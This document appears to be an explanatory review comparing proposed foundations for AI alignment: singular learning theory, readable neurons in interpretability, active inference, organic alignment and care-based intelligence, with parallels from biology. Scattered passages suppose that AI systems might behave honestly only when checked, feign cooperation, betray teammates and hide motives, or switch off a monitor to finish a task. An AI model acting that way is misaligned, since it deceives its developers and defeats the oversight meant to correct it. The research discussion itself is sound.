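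In a network with one parameter, w, λ is the exponent that relates the range of acceptable values of w to a small limit ε on the loss. If the loss is w², it stays below ε when w is within √ε of zero, so the range is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near zero, so the range is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. In a model without redundancy, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be far lower.

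For a region of settings around a solution, the theory gives the approximation

F = nL + λ log n

- F is the free energy. The lower it is, the more probability a Bayesian learner gives to the region.
- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the average loss per example, so nL is the total penalty for errors.
- λ log n is the penalty for needing precise parameters. With n examples, a learner can hardly detect differences in loss smaller than about 1/n. The share of settings within 1/n of the best loss is roughly (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that share is λ log n.

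The full formula has further terms, but they grow more slowly. Errors matter more as data accumulate, because going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 makes nL ten times as large but raises log n only from 6.9 to 9.2.

Suppose solution A is accurate but needs precise parameters (L = 0.10, λ = 20), and solution B is less accurate but works with less precise parameters (L = 0.12, λ = 5).

| Examples | Solution | nL | λ log n | F |
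|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A | 100 | 138.2 | 238.2 |
| 1,000 | B | 120 | 34.5 | 154.5 |
| 10,000 | A | 1,000 | 184.2 | 1,184.2 |
| 10,000 | B | 1,200 | 46.1 | 1,246.1 |

The odds favour B at 1,000 examples and A at 10,000. The switch comes abruptly at about 6,600 examples, where every 100 further examples multiply the odds in favour of A by about six. The theory therefore suggests that learning should proceed in stages, moving suddenly from simple solutions to more accurate and complicated ones.

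Developers instead train a network by starting from one setting of its parameters and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the loss. Whether the formula is useful for understanding that process is an empirical question.

### Developmental stages in small transformers

To find out, researchers need to measure λ in a real network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a practical method. The researcher starts from the trained parameters and takes many small, partly random steps, with a penalty for straying too far. If the solution is tolerant, the loss hardly rises along the way. The estimate is

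λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the start)

where β controls how freely the search can wander. If nβ is 30 and the loss rises by 0.5 on average, the estimate is 15.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this method throughout the training of two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 and learned to solve simple regression problems from examples in its input. The team plotted λ over time and marked a stage boundary at each plateau before looking for what had changed in the network.

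The language model developed in five stages. It first learned which tokens tend to follow which, and then longer common phrases. In the third and fourth stages it built an induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text. If a story mentions "Marta Quell" and the word "Marta" later appears again, one part of the circuit has recorded which token preceded each token, and another part uses this record to find the earlier "Marta" and copy what followed it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that Hoogland and colleagues did not determine the main change in the fifth stage. The regression model first learned the best answer it could give without using the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised in the kinds of problem common in its training data.

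The idea that an uneven landscape can produce stages has a precedent in biology. Hoogland and colleagues cite Conrad Waddington, whose heat-treated flies provided early evidence of genetic assimilation. He also pictured a developing embryo moving through a landscape of valleys.

Their evidence that λ tracks real changes is fairly good. Training runs from different random starting points had similar stages. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature did not show the same clear boundaries. Curvature is zero both at the bottom of a w⁴ valley and on completely flat ground, but λ distinguishes the two. The evidence that these changes in λ explain development is weaker. A network changes in many ways as it trains, so a team that already has its stage boundaries can probably find something that changed between most of them. λ also fell during some stages, although in the simplest version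 of the theory each transition raises it. Hoogland and colleagues say other patterns are possible and that the connection between Bayesian learning and ordinary training "remains to be understood".

### Changing what a network learns

Interventions provide better evidence than correlations. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the theory to choose training data that would change a network's internal structure. They first estimated how each measurable feature of the network would respond to a small change in the data mixture, then inverted this relationship to find the smallest change that would produce the desired response.

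In a language model with 3 million parameters, researchers gave more weight to the tokens that their method associated with the induction circuit, and the circuit formed sooner. When they gave these tokens less weight, it formed later or not at all. This gives the theory only limited support, because people might guess without knowing about λ that a model will learn to continue repeated phrases sooner if it sees more of them.

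Their other main experiment is a better test. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two different rules fit perfectly. Under the Nested rule, a string is valid if every bracket closes properly, as in "(()())". Under the Equal-Count rule, it only needs as many opening brackets as closing ones, so "))((" is also valid. When two solutions have equal loss, the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will favor the one with lower λ, by odds of about n to the power of the difference in λ, where n is the number of training examples. A difference of 0.5 gives odds of 100 to 1 at 10,000 examples. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affected the λ of each solution, reweighted the data accordingly and trained again. The share of models that learned each rule shifted as predicted. The most influential strings were almost nested or had almost equal counts,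 which also made sense to a human reader.

The mathematics has advanced too. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound on λ in a broad class of small networks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that the startup Resolution used AI agents to formalise the resolution of singularities, a theorem Watanabe's theory depends on. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in computing and produced some 600,000 lines. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of the theory. This makes the Bayesian mathematics more secure, but proofs about Bayesian learners cannot establish that ordinary training behaves like Bayesian learning.

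### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse made one of the best-known objections in the essay *My criticism of singular learning theory*. Skalse argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, that is, why they do well on examples outside their training data.

The bracket experiment shows why this is a serious problem. If the Equal-Count solution has the lower λ, the theory predicts that the learner will favour it, even if the developer wanted the Nested rule. A low λ means only that a solution tolerates imprecise parameters in this particular network. The formula doesn't guarantee that such a solution will also work outside the training data, yet real networks find solutions that do surprisingly often, and a full explanation of generalisation has to account for this.

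The experiments provide a partial reply. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training is a hypothesis, and they offer their results as evidence for it. They also don't need the right solution to have the lowest λ at the start, because they propose changing the data until it does. This is a good answer for somebody who wants to steer a network, but it leaves Skalse's question open. It also assumes that the developer can identify both solutions to compare them. That is easy with brackets but would be much harder with honesty, because a developer may not have a model known to be honest.

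The theory is therefore much better supported as a measurement tool than as a foundation for alignment. Researchers can estimate λ, use it to divide training into meaningful stages, and make some correct predictions with it in small networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, includes λ among the field's methods and describes it as a measure of a network's effective complexity. A foundation for alignment would need to do more, such as distinguish an honest model from one that behaves honestly only when it expects to be checked. Even general claims about the theory are usually more modest. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites arguments that the theory can be a framework for deep learning, and experiments that support its usefulness for understanding trained networks. By the labels used for the biological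 cases, the claim that the theory can be a foundation for alignment is unresolved.

### Why researchers stopped studying single neurons

Singular learning theory describes whole networks or large pieces of them. The other dispute is about neurons, the smallest working parts of a network. Most transformers contain MLP layers, each with thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, and multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it. The layer adds the result to the residual stream, the running internal state that later layers take as input.

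Early studies found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, which made networks harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one concept. The most famous was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if "cat" activates the first, "car" activates the second and "bridge" activates both. Each neuron then appears to have two unrelated meanings. A cat and a car together would activate the same neurons as a bridge, so the scheme works only if they seldom appear together.

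Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding. Instead of studying individual neurons, many researchers trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into a larger set of features that were easier to interpret, and studied those. If neurons were interpretable all along, much of this translation was unnecessary.

### Cammarata's reversal

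Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah had found some of the original evidence for it, a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

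Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same training data, but with design changes that engineers had later introduced to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. Retraining at sizes that differed by a factor of 300 tested whether networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons. If they do, smaller networks should mix more. Cammarata found that smaller networks used broader concepts instead, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each.

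The figures for language models are less certain. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing.

That is a weakness because Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns as the network trains. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history is plausible, and Cammarata can check it by watching the neuron during training. But a reader can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps. Without an agreed limit on how far apart related jobs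 can be, a high percentage may partly reflect how loosely the person counting defines "related". Biologists had the same problem with a definition of niche construction that covered nearly everything organisms do.

### Two other ways of measuring neurons

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) relied less on judgements about relatedness. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those sub-networks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

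They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested what another model could do with it. From the descriptions, the second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but the comparison was with random text, which made the task fairly easy. For example, random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a neuron for Colorado is easy to predict. In harder tests, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, and the model could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

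In Anthropic's study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked mainly at what a neuron adds to the output, and less at what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron would seem polysemantic, but its output is the same in both cases.

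Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers to test their interpretations. They found that:

- a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled;
- its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers;
- researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented related concepts.

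Both companies' researchers concluded that neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed, but their headline numbers measure different things. Cammarata's 90% is about how many jobs a neuron has in total. The 1% is about how often a neuron does two unrelated things at once, so a neuron with ten unrelated jobs could still pass on this second measure if it did them one at a time. The idea was not new. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders.

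Practical tests may be more informative than either percentage. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons selected to detect harmful text. They generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Such uses now matter more at Anthropic, whose interpretability team has turned towards work likely to help safety within 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

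### The first objections

Eighteen days after Goodfire's companion paper, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which extended the earlier test from one model to 23, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
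|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Goodfire had also left one sub-network untouched because the model uses it for every token. After including it, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the figure to 12%.

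These results are compatible with Cammarata's main claim, because each of the 286,000 neurons could still have one clear meaning. But they show that readable neurons are not enough to make a large model easy to understand, because no person can follow an explanation with 286,000 parts for every token. Researchers would still need a way to group or summarise the neurons. The group had not yet tested the 90% figure, but planned a study in which people or models would label neurons.

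Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides may be partly right. Linsefors expects networks to compress concepts in the residual stream, where the need is much greater, but not in MLP neurons, where overlapping concepts would create too much noise. If so, Cammarata is right about neurons, but superposition could still correctly describe the residual stream.

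Findings from public models also may not apply to the models that matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, LessWrong contributor testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work and thought at least some of it should transfer, but pointed out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs.

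### Why the tests took weeks

Cammarata's essay, the companion paper, Anthropic's posts and the test on 23 models all appeared within about two months, whereas nearly three decades passed between the naming of niche construction and its list of ten predictions. The difference is mostly due to what each field studies. Anyone can download an open model, record every neuron, and switch one off without disturbing the others. The companion paper also gave a number and a procedure for measuring it, so inneratom-ai could repeat the measurement without first arguing about what the number meant.

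Researchers can also rerun a network's training. Biologists who test plasticity-first evolution have to use living relatives in place of extinct ancestors, but Hoogland and colleagues could save the network itself at any point in training. Wang and Murfet could change the data and see whether the network developed a different algorithm. This is close to the experiment that Uller and colleagues wanted for plasticity, in which similar populations start with one difference and researchers compare how they evolve.

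The advantage does not extend to every question. Researchers cannot use computation to settle how closely related two jobs must be to count as one, just as biologists could not use experiments to settle what to call an evolutionary process. Skalse's question about generalisation also remains open, even though supporters of singular learning theory have the same access to networks as everyone else.

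A claim that is easy to check may still go unchecked. The car-and-dog circuit helped persuade much of the field that networks store concepts in unrelated neurons. Cammarata says it was the only example its two discoverers showed, and the only one Cammarata ever saw. About seven years passed before Cammarata reported that nothing in the network used the hidden car information.

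## Active inference and organic alignment: theories of life offered as foundations for AI safety

Singular learning theory and the neuron dispute are about how networks compute. Other proposals challenge what alignment researchers mean by a goal, using concepts taken from living things. Cells, animals and societies already have goals and often cooperate, so supporters of these proposals think a theory of life is a better starting point than a machine with human values added.

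Three prominent proposals are active inference, organic alignment, and an account of intelligence based on care. Their supporters overlap with the biologists who argue that all organisms are agents. Softmax, the company behind organic alignment, has listed Michael Levin, Denis Noble and Erik Hoel among its collaborators.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free-energy principle, which starts from the fact that a living thing survives only in a narrow range of conditions. Being on a beach, for example, is a very improbable state for a fish. The "surprise" of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, and Friston argues that organisms survive by keeping surprise low.

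An organism usually can't calculate surprise directly. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) explains that it can instead use variational free energy, which depends only on its sensory input and its internal model of what causes that input. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so an organism that keeps the first low also limits the second. The formula, as *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives it in a theory of alignment, is

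F = E[ln q(s) − ln p(s, o)] = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

- s is the hidden state of the world and o is the observation.
- p is the organism's generative model, which assigns a probability to every combination of hidden state and observation.
- q is the organism's current belief about the hidden state, and E is an average weighted by that belief.
- D measures how far the belief is from the best one available given the observation. It is zero when they match.
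- −ln p(o) is the surprise.

(Singular learning theory also has a quantity called free energy, but there it scores a region of a network's parameters. Here it scores a belief about the world.)

Suppose a mouse hears a rustle that could mean a cat is nearby. In the mouse's model, a cat is nearby 20% of the time, and the mouse hears a rustle 80% of the time when there is a cat and 5% when there isn't. The probability of a cat and a rustle together is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability of a rustle without a cat is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A rustle therefore has a probability of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 and a surprise of 1.61.

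| Mouse's belief that a cat is nearby | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.83 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 0 |
| 95% | 1.70 | 0.09 |

Free energy is lowest at 80%, which is also the answer Bayes' theorem gives (0.16 / 0.20). In this theory, perception is the process of moving towards that belief.

Active inference extends the principle to action. The mouse can't get below 1.61 by changing its beliefs, but it can act to change what it hears. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) compares the mechanism to a reflex. The brain predicts the signal from the muscles' stretch receptors, and the muscles tighten or relax until the signal matches the prediction.

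The mouse's model gives silence a probability of 80%, so silence has a surprise of only 0.22. If the mouse would hear a rustle half the time in long grass and a tenth of the time in its burrow, the average surprise is 0.92 in the grass and 0.36 in the burrow, so the mouse goes to the burrow. The full formula, called expected free energy, also favours actions that reduce uncertainty, so a mouse that follows it may look around first.

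Preferences in active inference are therefore a kind of expectation, and the mouse seeks silence because its model assigns silence a high probability. With the two probabilities swapped, the same equations would keep it in the grass with the cat. Evolution gave real mice suitable expectations, but an AI system gets its expectations from its designers or training. Active inference describes how an agent pursues its preferences, but alignment researchers would still have to work out which preferences to give it and how to check that it has them.

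### A principle that nobody can refute and models that somebody can

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, write that the principle is "not a falsifiable theory about the way 'things' behave". Many biological theories describe what things must do in order to exist. The free-energy principle starts from a definition of a "thing" and derives what things must do if they exist. Friston and his co-authors compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which helps a physicist simulate a particular throw of a ball but doesn't explain how to throw one.

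A researcher gets a testable theory by committing to a specific generative model. The best-known example is predictive coding, a theory of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In the version that Friston and Parr describe, cells in the deeper layers send predictions to areas closer to the senses, and cells nearer the surface send prediction errors in the other direction. If recordings showed the opposite arrangement, they would refute this theory of the cortex but not the free-energy principle.

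Some specific models are also hard to test. Friston and Parr link many neurological and psychiatric conditions to errors in precision, the weight that the brain gives to a prediction error. If a psychiatrist can attribute one symptom to too much precision and another to too little, testing the explanation requires an independent measurement of precision. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* (2026) raises a similar concern in its subtitle, "mechanistic model or metaphorical re-description?"

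### Does it describe everything?

The definition of a "thing" depends on a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states that separates a system's internal states from the outside world. Anyone who knew the boundary's exact state would learn nothing more about the inside by looking outside. For a cell, the boundary is roughly the membrane.

Some critics think this definition fits too few systems. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out that X-rays reach neurons without passing through the senses, so a brain's blanket is only approximate. The version it examines also assumes that the organism and its environment together have settled into a steady pattern. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai used a counterexample to prove that a step in the original argument was wrong as stated.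 They added that these problems do not conclusively rule out that the general ideas are worth pursuing. Laudan similarly distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it.

Defenders have answered part of this criticism. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports that a newer version of the mathematics, based on a system's path over time, avoids assumptions about its steady state. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket and so fall outside the principle. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that essentially all systems have one as the number of variables grows, if incompletely sealed "soft" blankets count.

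This reply strengthens the opposite objection, that the principle may only redescribe what a system does. If nearly every complicated system qualifies, a biologist learns little about a brain by showing that it does too. Critics also say the principle's supporters confuse a model with the thing it represents when they call a physical process "inference".

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, deny that they confuse the map with the territory. They say the principle models the part of the world that "behaves as if it were a map". A meteorologist, for example, can model a barometer without confusing that model with the barometer's own record of air pressure. This answers the charge well, but they also accept a reading on which anything coupled to another thing holds a model of it in a "very trivial sense". In that sense, a stone's temperature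 is an estimate of the sunlight falling on it.

An irrefutable principle can still be useful. Biologists constantly use the Price equation, which is also irrefutable, but they can't learn anything about a population from it until they measure that population. The free-energy principle has the same limit in alignment. It would apply equally well to an AI system that served people and one that deceived them, so a developer could not use it to tell the two apart.

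### Active inference as a theory of alignment

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues applied active inference to AI in a 2022 white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. They describe networks of people and machines that share parts of their models of the world, and think collective intelligence depends on shared narratives and goals. On this view, an aligned system is one whose model overlaps with people's in the right places. They also treat curiosity as a basic drive, whereas a system trained only to maximise a reward need not seek information it lacks.

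This could help with safety, because a system that is unsure what somebody wants has a reason to ask before acting. But alignment researchers had already used ordinary decision theory to propose machines that are uncertain about their users' preferences. To show that active inference adds something, its supporters would need to train comparable systems by both methods and find that theirs asks, stops or avoids harm more reliably. Failure to find an improvement would count against active inference as a method for alignment, though not against the free-energy principle.

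In 2025, researchers at VERSES, the company where Ramstead worked, published AXIOM, a system that other people can test. It learned simple video games from 10,000 steps of play each. This result shows how quickly a system can learn, but it shows little about alignment because the designers chose the goal of each game.

Even a design sympathetic to these theories may add its safety features separately. *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture* (2026) proposes an AI system driven by a quantity that resembles free energy. It also requires that people be able to audit and reverse the system's changes and trace their causes. It states that these properties do not emerge from minimising free energy, so engineers have to build them in.

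### Organic alignment

Emmett Shear, who co-founded the video site Twitch and briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, started Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. The company's mission statement, *scaling alignment*, defines alignment as shared fundamental goals. Softmax calls alignment "organic" when individuals depend on each other and adopt the flourishing of the whole group as a common goal. Its main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but both help keep the organism alive.

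Softmax calls the usual approach "hierarchical" because a person or a set of rules controls the AI. It argues that this works until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. Control would then fail when people most need it, whereas organic alignment should improve as agents become smarter and better at aligning themselves.

The first half of this argument describes a real weakness of control. The second half assumes that smarter agents will use their ability to cooperate, but intelligence also makes an agent better at pretending to cooperate. Shear has acknowledged that organic alignment needs constant work and can fail in its own way. He has compared its failures to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups.

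The comparison with cells is also weaker than it looks. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so a liver cell that leaves no descendants outside the body still helps copies of its genes reach the next generation through eggs or sperm. People and AI systems have no such common interest. The immune system also kills many cells that stop cooperating, so the example meant to show alignment without control includes a good deal of control.

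Readers raised related objections early on. *alignment first intelligence later*, a post by a researcher whom Softmax had funded, argued that AI laboratories are wrong to build powerful systems first and hope to align them afterwards. A commenter on the post replied that human groups formed in this "organic" way have produced tyrants such as Stalin, and that AI systems might come to see people as parasites on the group. The commenter could not find an answer from Softmax.

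The second objection is more serious because Softmax's definition requires mutual dependence. A company's AI agents may depend on people today for electricity, repairs and instructions. If machines could eventually supply all of these themselves, they would no longer depend on people, though people would still depend on them. Softmax would then need another reason to expect the machines to keep the shared goal.

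### The red and blue buttons

Softmax gave a partial answer in *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), which discusses a poll where everyone privately presses one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Anyone who presses red is safe, but in a group of 100, 49 blue votes lead to 49 deaths, while 51 lead to none.

Agarwal reports that AI models often chose blue when they answered quickly and more often chose red when they reasoned at length. The proposed explanation is that models learn cooperative habits from human text and from training on people's ratings, while training on mathematics and programming teaches them to find the best move while holding everything else fixed. Agarwal warns that the results are not conclusive, because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Red is also not obviously the antisocial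 choice, since everyone lives if everyone presses it. The best vote depends on what the other voters do.

Agarwal concludes that current methods do not train models alongside other agents whose behaviour also changes, and proposes "reinforcement learning from social evolution". Models would learn to bargain, maintain a reputation and repair trust in settings where these skills affect the outcome. Agarwal also wants alignment to be continual, because people's values change and a system aligned only with the preferences of 2026 would eventually serve nobody well.

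The essay discusses the risks more openly than the mission statement does. It lists cancer, slavery and factory farming among the products of natural cooperation, and acknowledges that groups of AI agents might learn to betray others and hide their motives. This answers the complaint that Softmax never mentions such failures, but the essay doesn't explain how the proposed training would prevent them.

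### What Softmax had released by late 2026

Softmax has published a good deal of software, including Metta AI, an open-source project for studying how cooperation emerges among learning agents. *The alignment league benchmark*, also from Softmax, describes games that measure how good a teammate an agent is. The benchmark puts agents into random teams to find the ones whose teams do better. If an agent's teams average 60 points and similar teams without it average 50, it is a good teammate even if it scores little by itself.

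In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents gather resources and defend a colony on an asteroid. They can communicate only by moving and showing symbols such as a heart, so they have to work out what their teammates intend. Cogs vs Clips was the only game listed when Softmax wrote its description of *CoGames*, the package for running the benchmark.

The benchmark measures whether agents can cooperate, not whether they want to. The game gives every member of a team the same score, so it supplies the shared goal that organic alignment is supposed to explain. Deceiving people also requires being good at reading them. Softmax plans later games in which agents must develop shared goals, as well as tests with human players.

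By October 2026 Softmax presented itself mainly as a platform of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents, though it still called itself a research lab and linked to its original mission. It was actively developing the software, and a November 2026 version of its *Coworld* package lets people and AI agents play in the same match, which is one requirement for testing alignment with people.

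Published results are much harder to find. In November 2026 Softmax's *Essays and research* listed essays, including Bloomin and Shear's survey of AI alignment, but no research papers of its own. The benchmark's description gives no scores. The company says on its home page that skills such as cooperation and negotiation carry over from its games to the real world, but cites no test of this.

Softmax says its first goal is to produce agents that learn to align in small groups, and to check its theoretical tools on them. It doesn't say what result would make it give up the theory, but its own argument suggests one. If smarter agents are better at staying aligned, larger models trained in Softmax's games should betray their teammates less often than smaller ones when betrayal would benefit them and nobody could detect it. If they did so more often, that would be strong evidence against the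 central claim. Researchers could run this experiment with existing models, and should include teammates that have nothing useful to offer, because people may one day be in that position. Until somebody runs it, organic alignment is best labelled "unresolved".

### Intelligence as care

Levin and four co-authors, including Thomas Doctor and Olaf Witkowski, proposed a different foundation in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence* (2022). They describe an agent as something that tries to reduce stress, the gap between how things are and how it needs them to be. Care is its concern with closing such gaps. A bacterium is concerned only with nearby chemicals over a short time, while a person can worry about how the climate will change after they die. Levin calls how far an agent's concerns extend in space and time its "cognitive light cone".

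On this account, an agent becomes more intelligent as it cares about more. The paper offers the Bodhisattva's vow, a Buddhist promise to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life, as a design principle for new forms of intelligence. For alignment, this would mean building systems whose concern can keep expanding to include other beings. Methods that give a system a fixed, narrow goal would not produce such systems.

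The weakness is that an agent can have wide concerns without being kind. A general who plans to conquer a continent over ten years has a much larger light cone than a nurse who wants one patient to recover tonight. Levin and his co-authors mean care for others' stress as well as one's own, but then the theory needs to explain why growing intelligence should produce that kind of care.

The paper is a theoretical argument and reports no trained AI system. Researchers could test part of it by training two sets of agents on the same tasks, rewarding one set only for its own success and the other also for the success of agents unlike itself. If caring about more things makes agents more intelligent, the second set should solve new problems better, including problems with no other agents in them. If it did not, the case for using the vow to build more capable systems would be weaker, although people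 might still want to use it for moral reasons.

### Biologists who doubt that machines can be agents

Softmax wants alignment among "all people, both human and digital", and Levin's group argues that an agent's material and origin should not decide how others treat it. Some biologists who take agency in organisms just as seriously reject extending it to machines. Soto and Sonnenschein, who work at Tufts as Levin does, argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own.

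Soto and Sonnenschein argue that only cells and organisms made of cells have agency. In their view, an agent must keep itself in existence and act on its surroundings for its own benefit, by norms it sets. A cell does this by making its own components, and it dies if it fails. Every cell also comes from an earlier cell, so it has a history that a flame, which can start from scratch, does not have. And a cell's activity cannot be separated from the molecules that make it up, whereas software can run on different computers. They conclude that when a machine appears to have a goal, the goal belongs to the people who built it.

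Parts of this could turn out to be wrong, because engineers might build a machine that repairs itself, makes its own parts and stops working if it fails to find energy. That would remove several of the differences, but not the requirement for a history of reproduction or for living material. If Soto and Sonnenschein treated those two as essential, no machine could count as an agent, and their conclusion would follow from the definition.

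If they are right, organic alignment loses much of its appeal, since a machine with nothing at stake cannot share a goal the way a cell does. But a program trained to finish a task may still deceive its developers or switch off a monitor to do so, whether or not the goal is truly its own. Soto and Sonnenschein also expect AI to do harm and support regulating it, but they hold its designers and users responsible. That is reasonable, but developers would still need a way to find out what a program will do before they release it.

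## Criteria that separated the cases, and how far they carry over to alignment

Organic alignment and the care-based account of intelligence are too new to judge by their results. Biologists have argued about unorthodox frameworks for much longer, so comparing the cases can show which features helped people reach a verdict. In the table, "fair" means supporters accurately described the existing theory and the evidence for it.

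| Framework | Discriminating prediction | Definition excludes something | Outsiders can repeat the measurement | Fair | Results beyond redescription | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria and chloroplasts as former bacteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted |
| Flagella as former spirochaetes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refuted (nobody found the predicted genes) |
| Directed mutation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuted, but biologists kept the finding |
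| Larval transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refuted |
| Niche construction | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Absorbed; steering of evolution unresolved |
| Plasticity-first evolution | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absorbed; frequency unresolved |
| Extended Evolutionary Synthesis | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly absorbed |
| Agency as a missing explanation | No | No | No | Partly | No | Unresolved |
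| Cell cognition as a driver of evolution | Partly | No | No | No | No | Unresolved, with little support |
| Singular learning theory | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Useful tool; foundational claim unresolved |
| Readable neurons | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unresolved |
| Active inference for alignment | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Unresolved |
| Organic alignment | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Unresolved |
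| Intelligence as care | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Unresolved |

Some of these scores are debatable. Singular learning theory, for example, gets "partly" for prediction because its successful predictions are about small networks, not about whether a model is honest.

### What the criteria tracked

Biologists reached a clear verdict on four of the nine biological frameworks: the claims about organelles, flagella, directed mutation and caterpillars. Only these four combined a discriminating prediction, a definition that excluded something and a measurement that outsiders could repeat. Three of the four central claims were wrong, so the combination shows only whether a field can settle a claim, which may still be false. This is useful to know because a field loses much less time to a testable error than to an untestable one. The rebuttal of larval transfer took two months, while biologists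 have argued for decades over whether niche construction is a process.

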